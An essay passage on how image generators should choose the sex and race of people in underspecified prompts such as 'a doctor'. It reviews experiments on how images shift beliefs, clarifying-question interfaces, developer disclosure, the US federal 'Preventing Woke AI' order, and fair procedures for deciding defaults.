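The usual objection to matching workforce statistics is that it entrenches the effects of past barriers. Today's workforce includes people who entered medical school decades ago, when the barriers were different, and a generator that copies it will keep showing those effects to people choosing careers now. But showing an unequal profession doesn't mean endorsing the inequality. If every generator drew women as half of all surgeons and chief executives, people might conclude that no inequality was left to fix.

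Both sides assume that people treat pictures as evidence about a profession. Someone who asks for "a typical hospital's surgical staff" may well be making a claim about the workforce, while someone who wants a picture of a doctor for a clinic's leaflet is not. Accuracy matters more for the first request, even though both leave the same traits unspecified.

Hardly anyone wants image generators to match statistics for every prompt. Stable Diffusion XL drew mostly Black people for prompts about criminals and the poor, and none of its 10,000 pictures for "terrorist" showed a White person. Even if arrest figures matched the pictures of criminals, most people who want pictures of doctors to match the profession's demographics would not want the generator to follow those figures, partly because arrests also depend on whom the police stop. Supporters of matching statistics can limit the rule to occupations,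 but they then need another principle to justify the limit.

Many prompts also don't specify a population to match. Ferreira points out that a technology conference in Silicon Valley would have a different mix of people from one in Nairobi, so a prompt for "a technology conference" has no correct mix until somebody supplies the place and time. The same is true of "a doctor". A developer who uses US statistics has in effect added "in the United States" to the prompt.

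### Do pictures change what people believe?

Whether a skewed default entrenches anything is partly an empirical question. Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015), in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, tested this with search results. They asked people in the United States what percentage of workers in various jobs were women. Two weeks later, they showed the same people eight pictures for a job, after manipulating the number of women in them. The participants chose one picture for a business presentation and then estimated the percentage again.

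On average, the pictures accounted for about 7 per cent of people's second estimate, and their earlier opinion accounted for most of the rest. If two people start with the same opinion and one sees only men while the other sees only women, their estimates should end up about 7 percentage points apart.

A rough calculation applies this result to doctors:

new estimate = 0.93 × old estimate + 0.07 × share of women in the pictures

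Someone who correctly believes that 37 per cent of doctors are women would lower the estimate to about 35 per cent after seeing Stable Diffusion XL's mix, and raise it to about 38 per cent after seeing equal numbers of men and women. So even people who care only about accuracy should prefer equal shares to this default. Both changes are tiny, though. If every viewing had the same effect, about ten viewings would close half the gap between a person's estimate and the pictures, but the experiment tested only one viewing and asked for the new estimate immediately afterwards.

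Guilbeault and colleagues ran an experiment after publishing their plan for it. A nationally representative sample of 423 Americans completed it. Participants searched Google for 22 occupations and uploaded either pictures or written descriptions, except for a control group, who searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. Everyone then rated which gender they associated with each occupation, from −1 to 1.

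The group that searched for pictures gave ratings that averaged 0.06 further from zero than those of either other group. This is a small effect, since the strength of an association can range from 0 to 1. It was larger for some jobs, such as "model", which had an average rating of −0.32 among people who read text and −0.62 among people who looked at pictures. On a test of unconscious associations between gender and subjects such as science, the picture group showed more bias than the control group, and still did three days later, but did not differ significantly from the text group. Guilbeault and colleagues call these test results only suggestive.

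This experiment is good evidence that pictures of jobs reinforce gender associations more than text does. It compared pictures with text, not one mix of people with another, so it doesn't show what a more balanced set of pictures would have done. Saying which gender you associate with a job is also different from believing something false about who does it.

Glickman and Sharot tested whether seeing AI pictures changes people's guesses about who does a job. They showed 100 people six real faces at a time, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and asked who was most likely to be a financial manager. Before seeing any AI pictures, people chose the White man 32 per cent of the time, about twice as often as chance. Some then saw Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers, 85 per cent of which showed White men, and chose White men significantly more often than before. People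 who saw abstract patterns instead did not. The task forced people to guess from a face, which exaggerates how much they rely on appearance in ordinary life.

*AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* compared different mixes of people. Its participants were US residents, and the researchers planned for 135 per group, enough to detect a medium-sized effect. In one of its four experiments, participants saw six chefs, dietitians or journalists, either all White or one from each of six racial groups, and then estimated what percentage of that profession in the United States was White. Another did the same for sex with accountants, mathematicians and tailors. In the other two, they estimated how many Middle Eastern men have beards and how many Middle Eastern women cover their heads.

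In all four experiments, people who saw the more varied set gave lower estimates than people who saw no pictures. The uniform sets raised the estimates for every question except the one about race in professions, where the change wasn't significant. It made no difference whether the researchers said the pictures came from AI or an artist. The article reports the statistical significance of the changes but doesn't give their sizes in numbers, so it's hard to tell whether they matter in practice.

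The study calls the lower estimates a reduction in bias, but it didn't compare any estimates with the true percentages. The varied pictures helped if people already overestimated the share of White dietitians, but otherwise they may have made people's beliefs less accurate. This is a serious possibility, because Kay and colleagues found that people's estimates of the share of men and women in different jobs were quite good before they saw any pictures.

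Together, these experiments give reason to think a default affects viewers as well as the person who typed the prompt. None of them measured career choices or hiring, so they don't show that image generators change either. They also can't settle which standard is best. Equal shares would pull beliefs about doctors towards 50 per cent women, and whether that is an improvement depends on whether the goal is to weaken a stereotype or to give viewers accurate beliefs.

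### Pushing against the stereotype

Some people would go beyond equality and show mostly the people viewers don't expect. Kay and colleagues' experiments included sets that reversed the real proportions. For doctors, this would mean 12 or 13 women out of 20. But there is no obvious way to reverse the shares of six racial groups.

The best argument for this standard is that generated pictures add to the others people see. Kay and colleagues found that when a job was held equally by men and women, about 45 per cent of the people in Google's image search results for it were women. If a generator drew women exactly half the time, their share of all the pictures would still be below half, so perhaps it should draw women more than half the time.

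But one product would have to distort its own output greatly to do this. Suppose one in ten of the pictures someone sees comes from the generator, and 45 per cent of the rest show women. The generator would have to draw women 95 per cent of the time to bring the total to 50 per cent. People who saw mostly the generator's pictures would then get a distorted impression.

Pictures that deliberately counter a stereotype have respectable precedents. Getty Images, a stock photo agency, worked with the women's organisation LeanIn.org to offer better and more varied pictures of working women. Customers know what that collection is for and choose to use it, but someone who types "a doctor" has not made that choice. A developer could reduce this difference by announcing that its defaults counter stereotypes, but many viewers would never hear about it.

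Such a default may also be unpopular. In a study by Kay and colleagues, people rating sets of search results preferred more men for jobs held mostly by men and more women for jobs held mostly by women. A developer who simply follows users' ratings will therefore probably end up with stereotypes.

### The same mix for every job

Unlike workforce statistics, population shares and equal shares have the advantage of giving every job the same mix. Stable Diffusion XL drew 88 per cent of security guards as Black and 81 per cent of accountants as White. If both jobs had the same mix, the pictures would no longer link either race to either job. A system could do this without workforce data.

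National population shares are also an intuitive target, because the pictured doctors would look like the public they serve. But small groups would rarely appear. A group that makes up 1 per cent of the population would be missing from 82 per cent of 20-picture batches. Using the world's population, as OpenAI said it did for DALL·E 2, would produce a mix that is unfamiliar almost everywhere. A clinic in rural Peru, for example, would get pictures of mostly Asian doctors. Supporters can reply that a global product needs some common starting point, and that the clinic can specify what it wants.

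A default that shows each group equally often makes small groups visible. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* calls equal shares perhaps the "most intuitive" target, though its method can aim for any other mix. The researchers fine-tuned 12 versions of Stable Diffusion XL, one for each combination of six races and two sexes, and had the system pick a version at random for each picture.

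The stronger objection to equal shares is that they depend on the list of groups. The classifier's training data had seven racial categories, but the researchers merged East Asian and Southeast Asian, leaving six. Among 20 doctors, equal shares would make nearly six East or Southeast Asian with the original seven categories, but only about three with the merged list. Critics can also fairly call an equal mix a fiction, since few real groups of doctors consist of six races in equal numbers, but this objection is weaker because an illustration doesn't have to match real demographics.

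The developer also needs to recognise the groups to check the result. The modified system's doctors were 50 per cent women, but the classifier labelled 6 per cent of the doctors Latino and 28 per cent Middle Eastern, against a target of 17 per cent for each. Much of this gap probably comes from the classifier. When the researchers tested it on pictures of people that Stable Diffusion XL had drawn as Latino, it labelled 42 per cent Latino and 36 per cent Middle Eastern.

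Images can also stereotype people even when groups appear in equal numbers. Stable Diffusion XL drew nearly all Middle Eastern men with beards, brown skin and traditional clothes. A system could include the right number of Middle Eastern doctors and still make them all look alike. None of the standards in the table would detect this, because they measure only how many members of each group appear, not how much those members vary.

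### The user's surroundings and past choices

In its 2025 addendum on GPT-4o, OpenAI wrote that its data did not imply one correct balance and that it was aiming for more localised output. This makes sense for a product used all over the world. A teacher in Nairobi who asks for "a doctor" probably wants someone who could work in a Nairobi hospital, and it seems unfair for her to have to add "Kenyan" to every prompt when a teacher in Ohio gets a suitable picture without naming a country.

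A user's location is a poor guide to where the picture is set. A journalist in Oslo may be illustrating an article about Kenya. Localisation can also confine people to what they already see. In a town where all the doctors are men, a girl who asks for a doctor would get a picture of a man, although other towns have plenty of women doctors. Supporters can answer that another default would serve her no better if she found its pictures foreign and ignored them. A developer could use the local mix for ethnicity and an even mix for sex, which would give her familiar surroundings and some women doctors.

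Past choices are riskier because they feed back into the default. Suppose a system starts with 37 per cent women, and each new batch copies the mix of the pictures the user kept from the last one. If the user is 1.2 times as likely to keep a picture of a man as a picture of a woman (an invented figure), the share of women falls to 33 per cent after one round and 19 per cent after five. A mild preference has become a strong default that nobody chose. The share would rise instead for a user who was more likely to keep pictures of women. The system could avoid this drift by asking users what they want and storing the answer as a setting, instead of guessing from their behaviour.

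A well-designed local default could use the place named in the prompt, or the user's own setting if the prompt names no place. But a new user who types only "a doctor" has supplied neither, so the developer still has to choose a mix to fall back on.

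## Who should decide: the user, the developer, the public or the state?

Someone has to decide what the default demographic mix is, when it applies and who may change it. Developers currently make most of these decisions. Users, the public and governments can also claim a say, but they differ in what they know, how they could act and whom they answer to.

### Asking the user

Usually only the user knows what the picture is for, so the simplest arrangement is to let users decide through their prompts. Anyone who wants a woman doctor in her sixties can ask for one. But people leave out details without noticing, and few want to write a paragraph about a doctor's appearance to illustrate a leaflet.

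Software can ask them instead. Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Elephant Flying?*, tested this on 1,200 ambiguous prompts. Many of the ambiguities were grammatical, as in "an elephant and a bird flying", which leaves it unclear whether the elephant flies. Another 355 prompts, such as "an image of a florist", left a person's sex, age and skin colour open. The method had three steps:

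1. A language model read the prompt and wrote a question, such as "Is the violinist a female?" In another version it listed possible scenes.
2. A person answered on the basis of an intended meaning that the benchmark supplied, or skipped the question if it didn't help.
3. Software added the answer to the prompt, and an image model drew four pictures.

Human judges found that the answers made the pictures more faithful overall, both for OpenAI's DALL·E and for a separate model, DALL·E Mega, but for some grammatical ambiguities the extra words made the pictures worse. The small language models of the time were also inconsistent at generating questions. One produced a useful question about a programmer but an irrelevant one about a biologist.

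The benchmark gave everyone in this test an intention, but someone who types "a florist" may have no view on the florist's sex and may find the question odd. Each question also settles only one trait, so covering sex, age and skin colour takes three questions for a florist and six for a doctor talking to a nurse.

Hahn, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty*, built agents that ask questions and show the user an editable "belief graph", a chart of the agent's estimates of what the user wants. For a prompt about a homemade breakfast, the graph might show a 9 per cent chance that the food is American and a 35 per cent chance that the picture includes a fork. The user can correct either estimate.

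They tested the agents on simulated users, which were language models that knew the target picture and answered 15 questions about it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best agent raised the match between the picture and the full description from 0.30 to 0.78 on one set of images, from 0.37 to 0.66 on another and from 0.35 to 0.96 on a third. The abstract claims at least a doubling, which isn't true of the second set. These are large gains, but real people might get bored of answering questions, and simulated users don't. The best agent also didn't use the belief graph to choose its questions, and it tended to ask open-ended ones, which take more effort to answer. So the case for the graph is based on people being able to see and edit it rather than on better scores.

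In a survey of 143 regular users of image generators, 91 per cent said that clarifying questions could or probably would help them. This figure measures their expectations, not their experience of using the feature.

One of the agents chooses its questions by multiplying how important a detail is by how uncertain the agent is about it, measured as entropy. As a result, the stronger a demographic stereotype is in the language model, the less likely the agent is to ask the user about it. If the agent puts the chance that "a doctor" means a man at 95 per cent, the entropy is 0.29 bits, while four equally likely materials for the desk give 2 bits. The agent will ask about the desk first unless it rates the doctor's sex about seven times as important.

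### What the questions cost

In *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation*, Wen, Hegemann and colleagues (2026) gave 128 people up to 15 minutes to create a design of their own, such as a logo or a bedroom. Half of them wrote and rewrote prompts. The others answered questions by choosing among sample pictures, and the software turned their choices into a prompt. The second group rated the match between their images and what they had in mind 19.8 per cent higher, and needed 4.88 rounds of image generation, compared with 8.06 for the first group. The two groups reported no significant difference in workload.

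According to the logs, the 64 people who used the new system gave 676 answers, more than ten each, to save about three rounds of generation. Most answers took a single click, so the effort may be worthwhile for a logo. It seems too much for a quick picture of a doctor, especially since participants found only about half of the questions useful.

A model that asks better questions needs fewer answers from the user. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) removed details from picture descriptions and rewarded a language model for recovering them by asking questions. When simulated users answered every question, the trained model recovered 78 per cent of the missing details and the untrained version recovered 28 per cent. The trained model recovered only 14 per cent when it asked nothing, so nearly all the benefit came from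 the answers.

Seventy-six people then used both versions to recreate pictures they could see, in 456 rounds. With the trained version they gave 2.81 answers per round instead of 4.90, finished in 440 seconds instead of 534, and got closer matches. The exchanges were longer, at 267 words instead of 195. Because both versions asked questions, the human study compares a good questioner with a poor one and doesn't show how people would have fared without questions.

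Software can also save effort by asking questions only when a request is vague. *Resolving Ambiguity in Composed Image Retrieval via Calibrated Interaction* (2026) applied this to image search, where the software asked a question for 47 per cent of queries.

For demographic traits, though, an efficient questioner would often stay silent. M R and colleagues define the value of a question roughly like this:

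value of asking = expected result after the answer − expected result without asking

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one user in five has a definite preference for the doctor's sex, that the default is wrong for half of those users, and that a new picture takes 30 seconds. Asking users which sex they want then saves three seconds on average, so if reading and answering the question takes five, the system shouldn't ask. This calculation covers only the user's convenience and leaves out any effect a skewed default has on people who later see the picture.

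### Settings and visible rewrites

A saved preference lets a user answer once for many pictures. The teacher in Nairobi could tell the system that she wants people who look Kenyan unless she says otherwise. The system would also have to override the setting when the context calls for it, or it would show the Founding Fathers as Kenyans. Some users may not want a company to keep a record of the ethnicity they prefer to see, particularly if it reveals their own.

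If the system has turned "a doctor" into "a South Asian woman in her fifties", it can show those words beside the picture and let the user change them. This takes almost no extra work, because the rewriter has already produced the text. A user who saw a Filipino man among the potato kings could delete that description from the prompt. But this works only where rewritten text exists, and models such as Qwen-Image may produce none.

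People may also not use the control. Wen and colleagues gave participants an editable list of everything the system had gathered about their wishes. Some praised it, and one said it showed that the AI had understood the request. But additions and changes to the list made up 13 per cent of all actions, and participants rejected the suggested answers and wrote their own less than 5 per cent of the time. Either the suggestions were good or typing an alternative was too much trouble, and the study doesn't show which. If typing was too much trouble, the language model's suggestions partly determined what participants chose.

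A more basic limit is that users can't correct a bias they don't notice, and Wen and colleagues concede that users who share a bias may not notice it. Someone who expects an accountant to be a white man won't see anything to edit in a prompt that just asks for "an accountant".

Even good controls help only the users who use them, and the default applies to all other requests, which may be the majority. Stable Diffusion XL drew women in about 5 per cent of its pictures of doctors. If one user in five specified a sex and half of those asked for a woman, women would appear in 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 14 per cent, of the pictures. When a program illustrates thousands of web pages overnight, nobody is available to answer clarifying questions.

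Refusing to draw a doctor until the user says what the doctor should look like would remove the default, but probably nobody would accept the inconvenience. It would also push users towards competitors that draw the doctor without asking.

### The developer's claim

A user sees one picture, but the developer can generate thousands, measure their demographic mix and change it for everyone at once. The developer also knows which remedies work and which ruin the picture. Every image generator must ship with some default, and it seems reasonable that the company that builds it should choose that default and take responsibility for it.

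Users' ability to switch generators is only a limited check on a developer's choice of defaults. Users can't compare defaults that nobody publishes, and *IMPLICIT-Bench* found that competing generators share many of them.

After the Gemini affair, the programmer John Carmack argued that guardrails "should be public" and that their creators should "proudly stand behind their vision of what is best for society" (The Decoder, *Google's AI image generator overcompensates for racial bias, leading to historical inaccuracies*, 2024). He suspected that many of them were ashamed of that vision.

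Publishing the rewriting instructions would help outsiders find flaws in them. OpenAI's leaked instructions for DALL·E 3 required prompts to specify each person's descent. Anyone who read that rule could have asked how it would apply to a family of four, without generating any images. If Gemini had a similar rule and Google had published it before launch, historians could have pointed out that it needed an exception for historical scenes.

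Developers have reason to keep some guardrails private, since a published list of blocked words helps people get around the block. But publishing a rule about how often generated doctors are women gives nobody a dangerous capability. Companies more likely keep such rules secret because any stated mix would attract criticism from people who wanted a different one. That criticism would often come from the people the rule affects.

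Readers would need the measured results as well as the published wording, because the image model may not follow the wording. OpenAI's recent system cards leave out those results.

OpenAI publishes some of its rules. Its Model Spec describes how its models should behave, and its GPT-4o addendum deals directly with images of people. The addendum is fairly clear about what the model should do when the user or the context has specified a trait. For a prompt like "a doctor", which leaves such traits open, it only favours a move towards more localised output and sets no target.

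Businesses that build on a model could set some of the defaults themselves. A schoolbook publisher in Peru knows where its readers live and what its pictures are for, which OpenAI and Google don't, so it could choose a better default for its own product than any global one. With DALL·E 3, however, OpenAI and Microsoft didn't let such customers switch off the rewriting. Giving businesses more control also means that one more party can change a prompt without the user knowing. A property company could have its software show only white tenants in its advertisements. A user of that software might blame the image model, so users need to know who set the default.

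Disclosure doesn't answer the objection that a few companies would be setting norms for most of the world. A teacher in Lagos can read a published rule but has no vote on it. The people who write the rules may also overlook their own assumptions. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) quotes a complaint from within AI research that the field relies on "inherited thinking and sets of unquestioned values".

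Private influence over images isn't new. Film studios and stock photo agencies have long shaped how people picture doctors, without any public mandate. But critics can discuss a film director's choices, and an agency's customers can browse its collection. A person who asks a generator for one doctor sees neither the rule behind the image nor the alternatives.

### What the public wants

The public has a claim to a say in the decision that neither users nor developers can make on its behalf. Generated pictures reach people who never typed a prompt and depict groups whose members may have had no part in making them. People have an interest in a default if it affects how they think about a profession.

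Existing studies address narrower questions than who should decide. Kay and colleagues had people rate search results, and Shaw and colleagues had students choose pictures for a collage. Hahn and colleagues asked 143 users about their frustrations, and 60 per cent said that a generator's incorrect assumptions bothered them at least occasionally, but that figure includes assumptions about the kind of breakfast as well as about race. None of these studies shows what demographic mix a representative sample of the public would choose for "a doctor".

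A survey could ask the public, but the answers would depend heavily on the wording. "Should half the doctors in AI pictures be women?" and "Should AI change your request so that half the doctors are women?" could describe the same policy, yet many people might say yes to the first and no to the second. A fairer survey would show respondents batches of 20 doctors generated under different standards, label each batch with its standard, and ask separately about open prompts, historical prompts and traits the user has stated.

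A deliberative panel would go further than a survey. Its members, drawn at random from the population, would hear evidence and opposing arguments, discuss them, and make a recommendation. They could learn, for instance, that an even mix of races depends on how many racial categories the developer uses, which few survey respondents would think of. A panel would be slower and more expensive, and whoever chose the speakers could influence the outcome.

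Even knowing exactly what people want wouldn't always settle the matter. The share of women among pictured doctors does have a natural compromise, which is the median voter's ideal. If each voter prefers shares closer to their own ideal, the median would beat any other share in a majority vote between the two.

Race has no such compromise because there are several shares, which have to add up to 100 per cent. Suppose three equal blocs of voters each want their own group to make up 60 per cent of the pictures and the other two groups 20 per cent each. The median answer for every group is 20 per cent, which leaves 40 per cent of the pictures unassigned. The average is an even split, which is no bloc's first choice and isn't stable. If voters prefer whichever mix is closer to their ideal in straight-line distance, two blocs will outvote the third to replace the even split with 45 per cent for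 each of their own groups and 10 per cent for the third.

A majority can therefore deliberately do to a small group what a skewed default does unintentionally. It is also unclear which public to ask, since Peruvians, Kenyans and Americans use the same products. A separate panel for each country would suit a localised default but would do little for minorities within a country unless the panel's instructions protected them.

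### The US government as a customer

Altered historical figures are already a matter of official policy in the United States. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". According to the order's text on the White House's *Preventing Woke AI* page, one major model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings because it was trained to put diversity requirements ahead of accuracy. The order also says that another model refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but produced them for other races.

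The first example evidently refers to Gemini. The order states the cause more confidently than the evidence supports, since Google never explained what its "tuning" involved.

The order binds federal agencies, which may buy only large language models that follow two principles. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), calls these truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Truth-seeking includes giving priority to historical accuracy. The order also says that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private marketplace, so a company that doesn't sell to the government can ignore it.

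The order's best-known examples are pictures, but its rules cover language models. In a system like Gemini's in 2024, they would cover the assistant and any prompt rewriting it did, but perhaps not the separate image model. The distinction matters less for newer products that use one model for both text and pictures.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal purchasing, set out the details in its memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The memo gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to add the two principles to their contracts for language models and to create a way for staff to report outputs that violate them. Agencies must also review existing contracts and modify them where necessary, according to GovExec (2025). The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reports that companies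 must measure and disclose political bias in their models.

In practice the demands are modest. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, says the guidance doesn't ban any particular model and mostly requires vendors to explain how they built, trained and modified theirs. The guidance exempts national security systems under the Department of Defense, models under free open-source licences, and models that contractors use only for incidental administrative work. The March deadline has passed. The memo lapses on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it, according to Digital Policy Alert.

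The order's defenders have a reasonable argument. The order's opening, reproduced in George Mason University's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government, Executive Order 14319* (2025), says that Americans will rely on AI to learn and get information, and that social agendas built into a model can distort what they get. An agency that spends public money on a history lesson is entitled to an accurate one. Voters can remove the government that set the rule, but not Google's board. The order also allows for explicit requests. In The American Bazaar's summary, a model must not embed ideological biases "unless explicitly prompted by the user", so a federal employee could still ask for a diverse cast of Founding Fathers.

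Critics reply that the order replaces one official view with another. The American Bazaar quotes one who complained that AI companies end up "changing their speech to meet the political requirements of the moment". A later administration could use the same purchasing power to demand equal demographic shares in every picture. Many companies prefer to maintain one version of a product, so a rule for federal buyers may also affect private users who never agreed to it, although such light guidance makes that less likely.

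Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, objects instead that the memo lets vendors evaluate themselves and provides only weak scrutiny of existing contracts. If she is right, a company could declare its own model neutral without changing it.

The two principles also work much better for popes than for doctors. There is a historical record of who the popes were, but "a doctor" refers to nobody in particular, so there is no fact for the picture to match. An official might use the share of women among working doctors as the standard, but Stable Diffusion XL's unmodified default of 5 per cent women is further from that share than an even split is. A consistent demand for accuracy would therefore be a stronger objection to leaving the model alone than to adjusting it to show equal numbers of women and men.

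The neutrality principle could have the opposite effect. According to ETO AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025), the order requires developers not to encode partisan or ideological judgments *intentionally*. Nobody intended the 5 per cent default, so it would presumably pass. A developer who deliberately raised it to 50 per cent would have to show that this wasn't an ideological judgment. An agency that read the rule this way would favour whatever mix training produced, accurate or not.

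A government could instead require disclosure without dictating the demographic mix of the images. Much of the OMB guidance already consists of requests for information, but the answers go to the agency buying the model. A rule that made the same information public would come close to what Carmack wanted, and people who disagree about diversity could all use the information.

### Agreeing on a procedure

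People will keep disagreeing about what pictures of doctors should look like, so it may be easier to agree on how to decide. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) considers how to find fair principles for AI when people have different values.

One approach looks for an overlapping consensus, meaning principles that people already accept, each for their own reasons. Gabriel thinks talk of such a consensus for AI may be premature, but a small one seems to exist for images. Google's apology, OpenAI's rule for GPT-4o and the US order all give weight to what the user explicitly asks for and treat historical accuracy as a proper default for historical figures, although the companies and the administration disagree about much else. This agreement doesn't extend to the demographic mix for an open prompt, and two companies and a government don't represent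 humanity as a whole.

Another approach is to look for principles that people would agree to if nobody could impose their view on anyone else. Gabriel takes it from the philosopher John Rawls, who imagined people choosing principles behind a "veil of ignorance". They don't know what position they will have in society or even what moral beliefs they will hold, so they can't design the rules to suit themselves.

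People choosing rules for image generators behind a veil of ignorance would not know their own identities or views. Any of them might be a history teacher, a Latina surgeon, a designer in a hurry or a man who has only seen white doctors. They might believe that pictures should match the workforce, or that they should show every group equally. They would have good reason to reject hidden rewriting that overrides a stated request, because the request could be theirs. They would also be wary of a default that almost never shows some group, since they might belong to it, and of letting any one faction set the demographic mix for everyone, since they might be in another.

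That rules out many options, including Gemini's soldiers and a default with 1 woman among 20 doctors, but it doesn't select a mix. For sex, the remaining choice is mostly between 7 women in 20 and 10 in 20, and a person who could end up on either side might accept either number. For race, the standards still range from 3 white doctors to 13, and there is no obvious way to choose among them from behind the veil.

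A hypothetical agreement is also unsatisfactory because nobody actually made it. A developer's ethics team could imagine itself behind the veil of ignorance, write down its conclusions and impose them on a billion users. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* argues that consensus is valuable only if it comes from deep and inclusive discussion, and that principles are legitimate only if people first have a recognised right to discuss and influence them. By that standard, a panel whose advice the developer must answer in public does more to make a decision legitimate than a cleverer argument inside the company.

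People with different values could most plausibly accept an arrangement that divides the decision. The image generator follows the user's explicit words first, then whatever the context determines, then the user's saved setting. It applies a default only if none of these settles the question. The developer or business that sets the default consults people outside the company, then publishes the rule and the measured results. A government can require accuracy in what it buys and disclosure from everyone. People who opposed the default can then at least see it, criticise it and change it for themselves.

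This does much less for people who only see the images. A patient who picks up a leaflet in a waiting room didn't write the prompt, has no setting to adjust and probably doesn't know that a generator drew the doctor on the cover. Only the people who choose the default, including the public to the extent it has a say, can take that patient into account.
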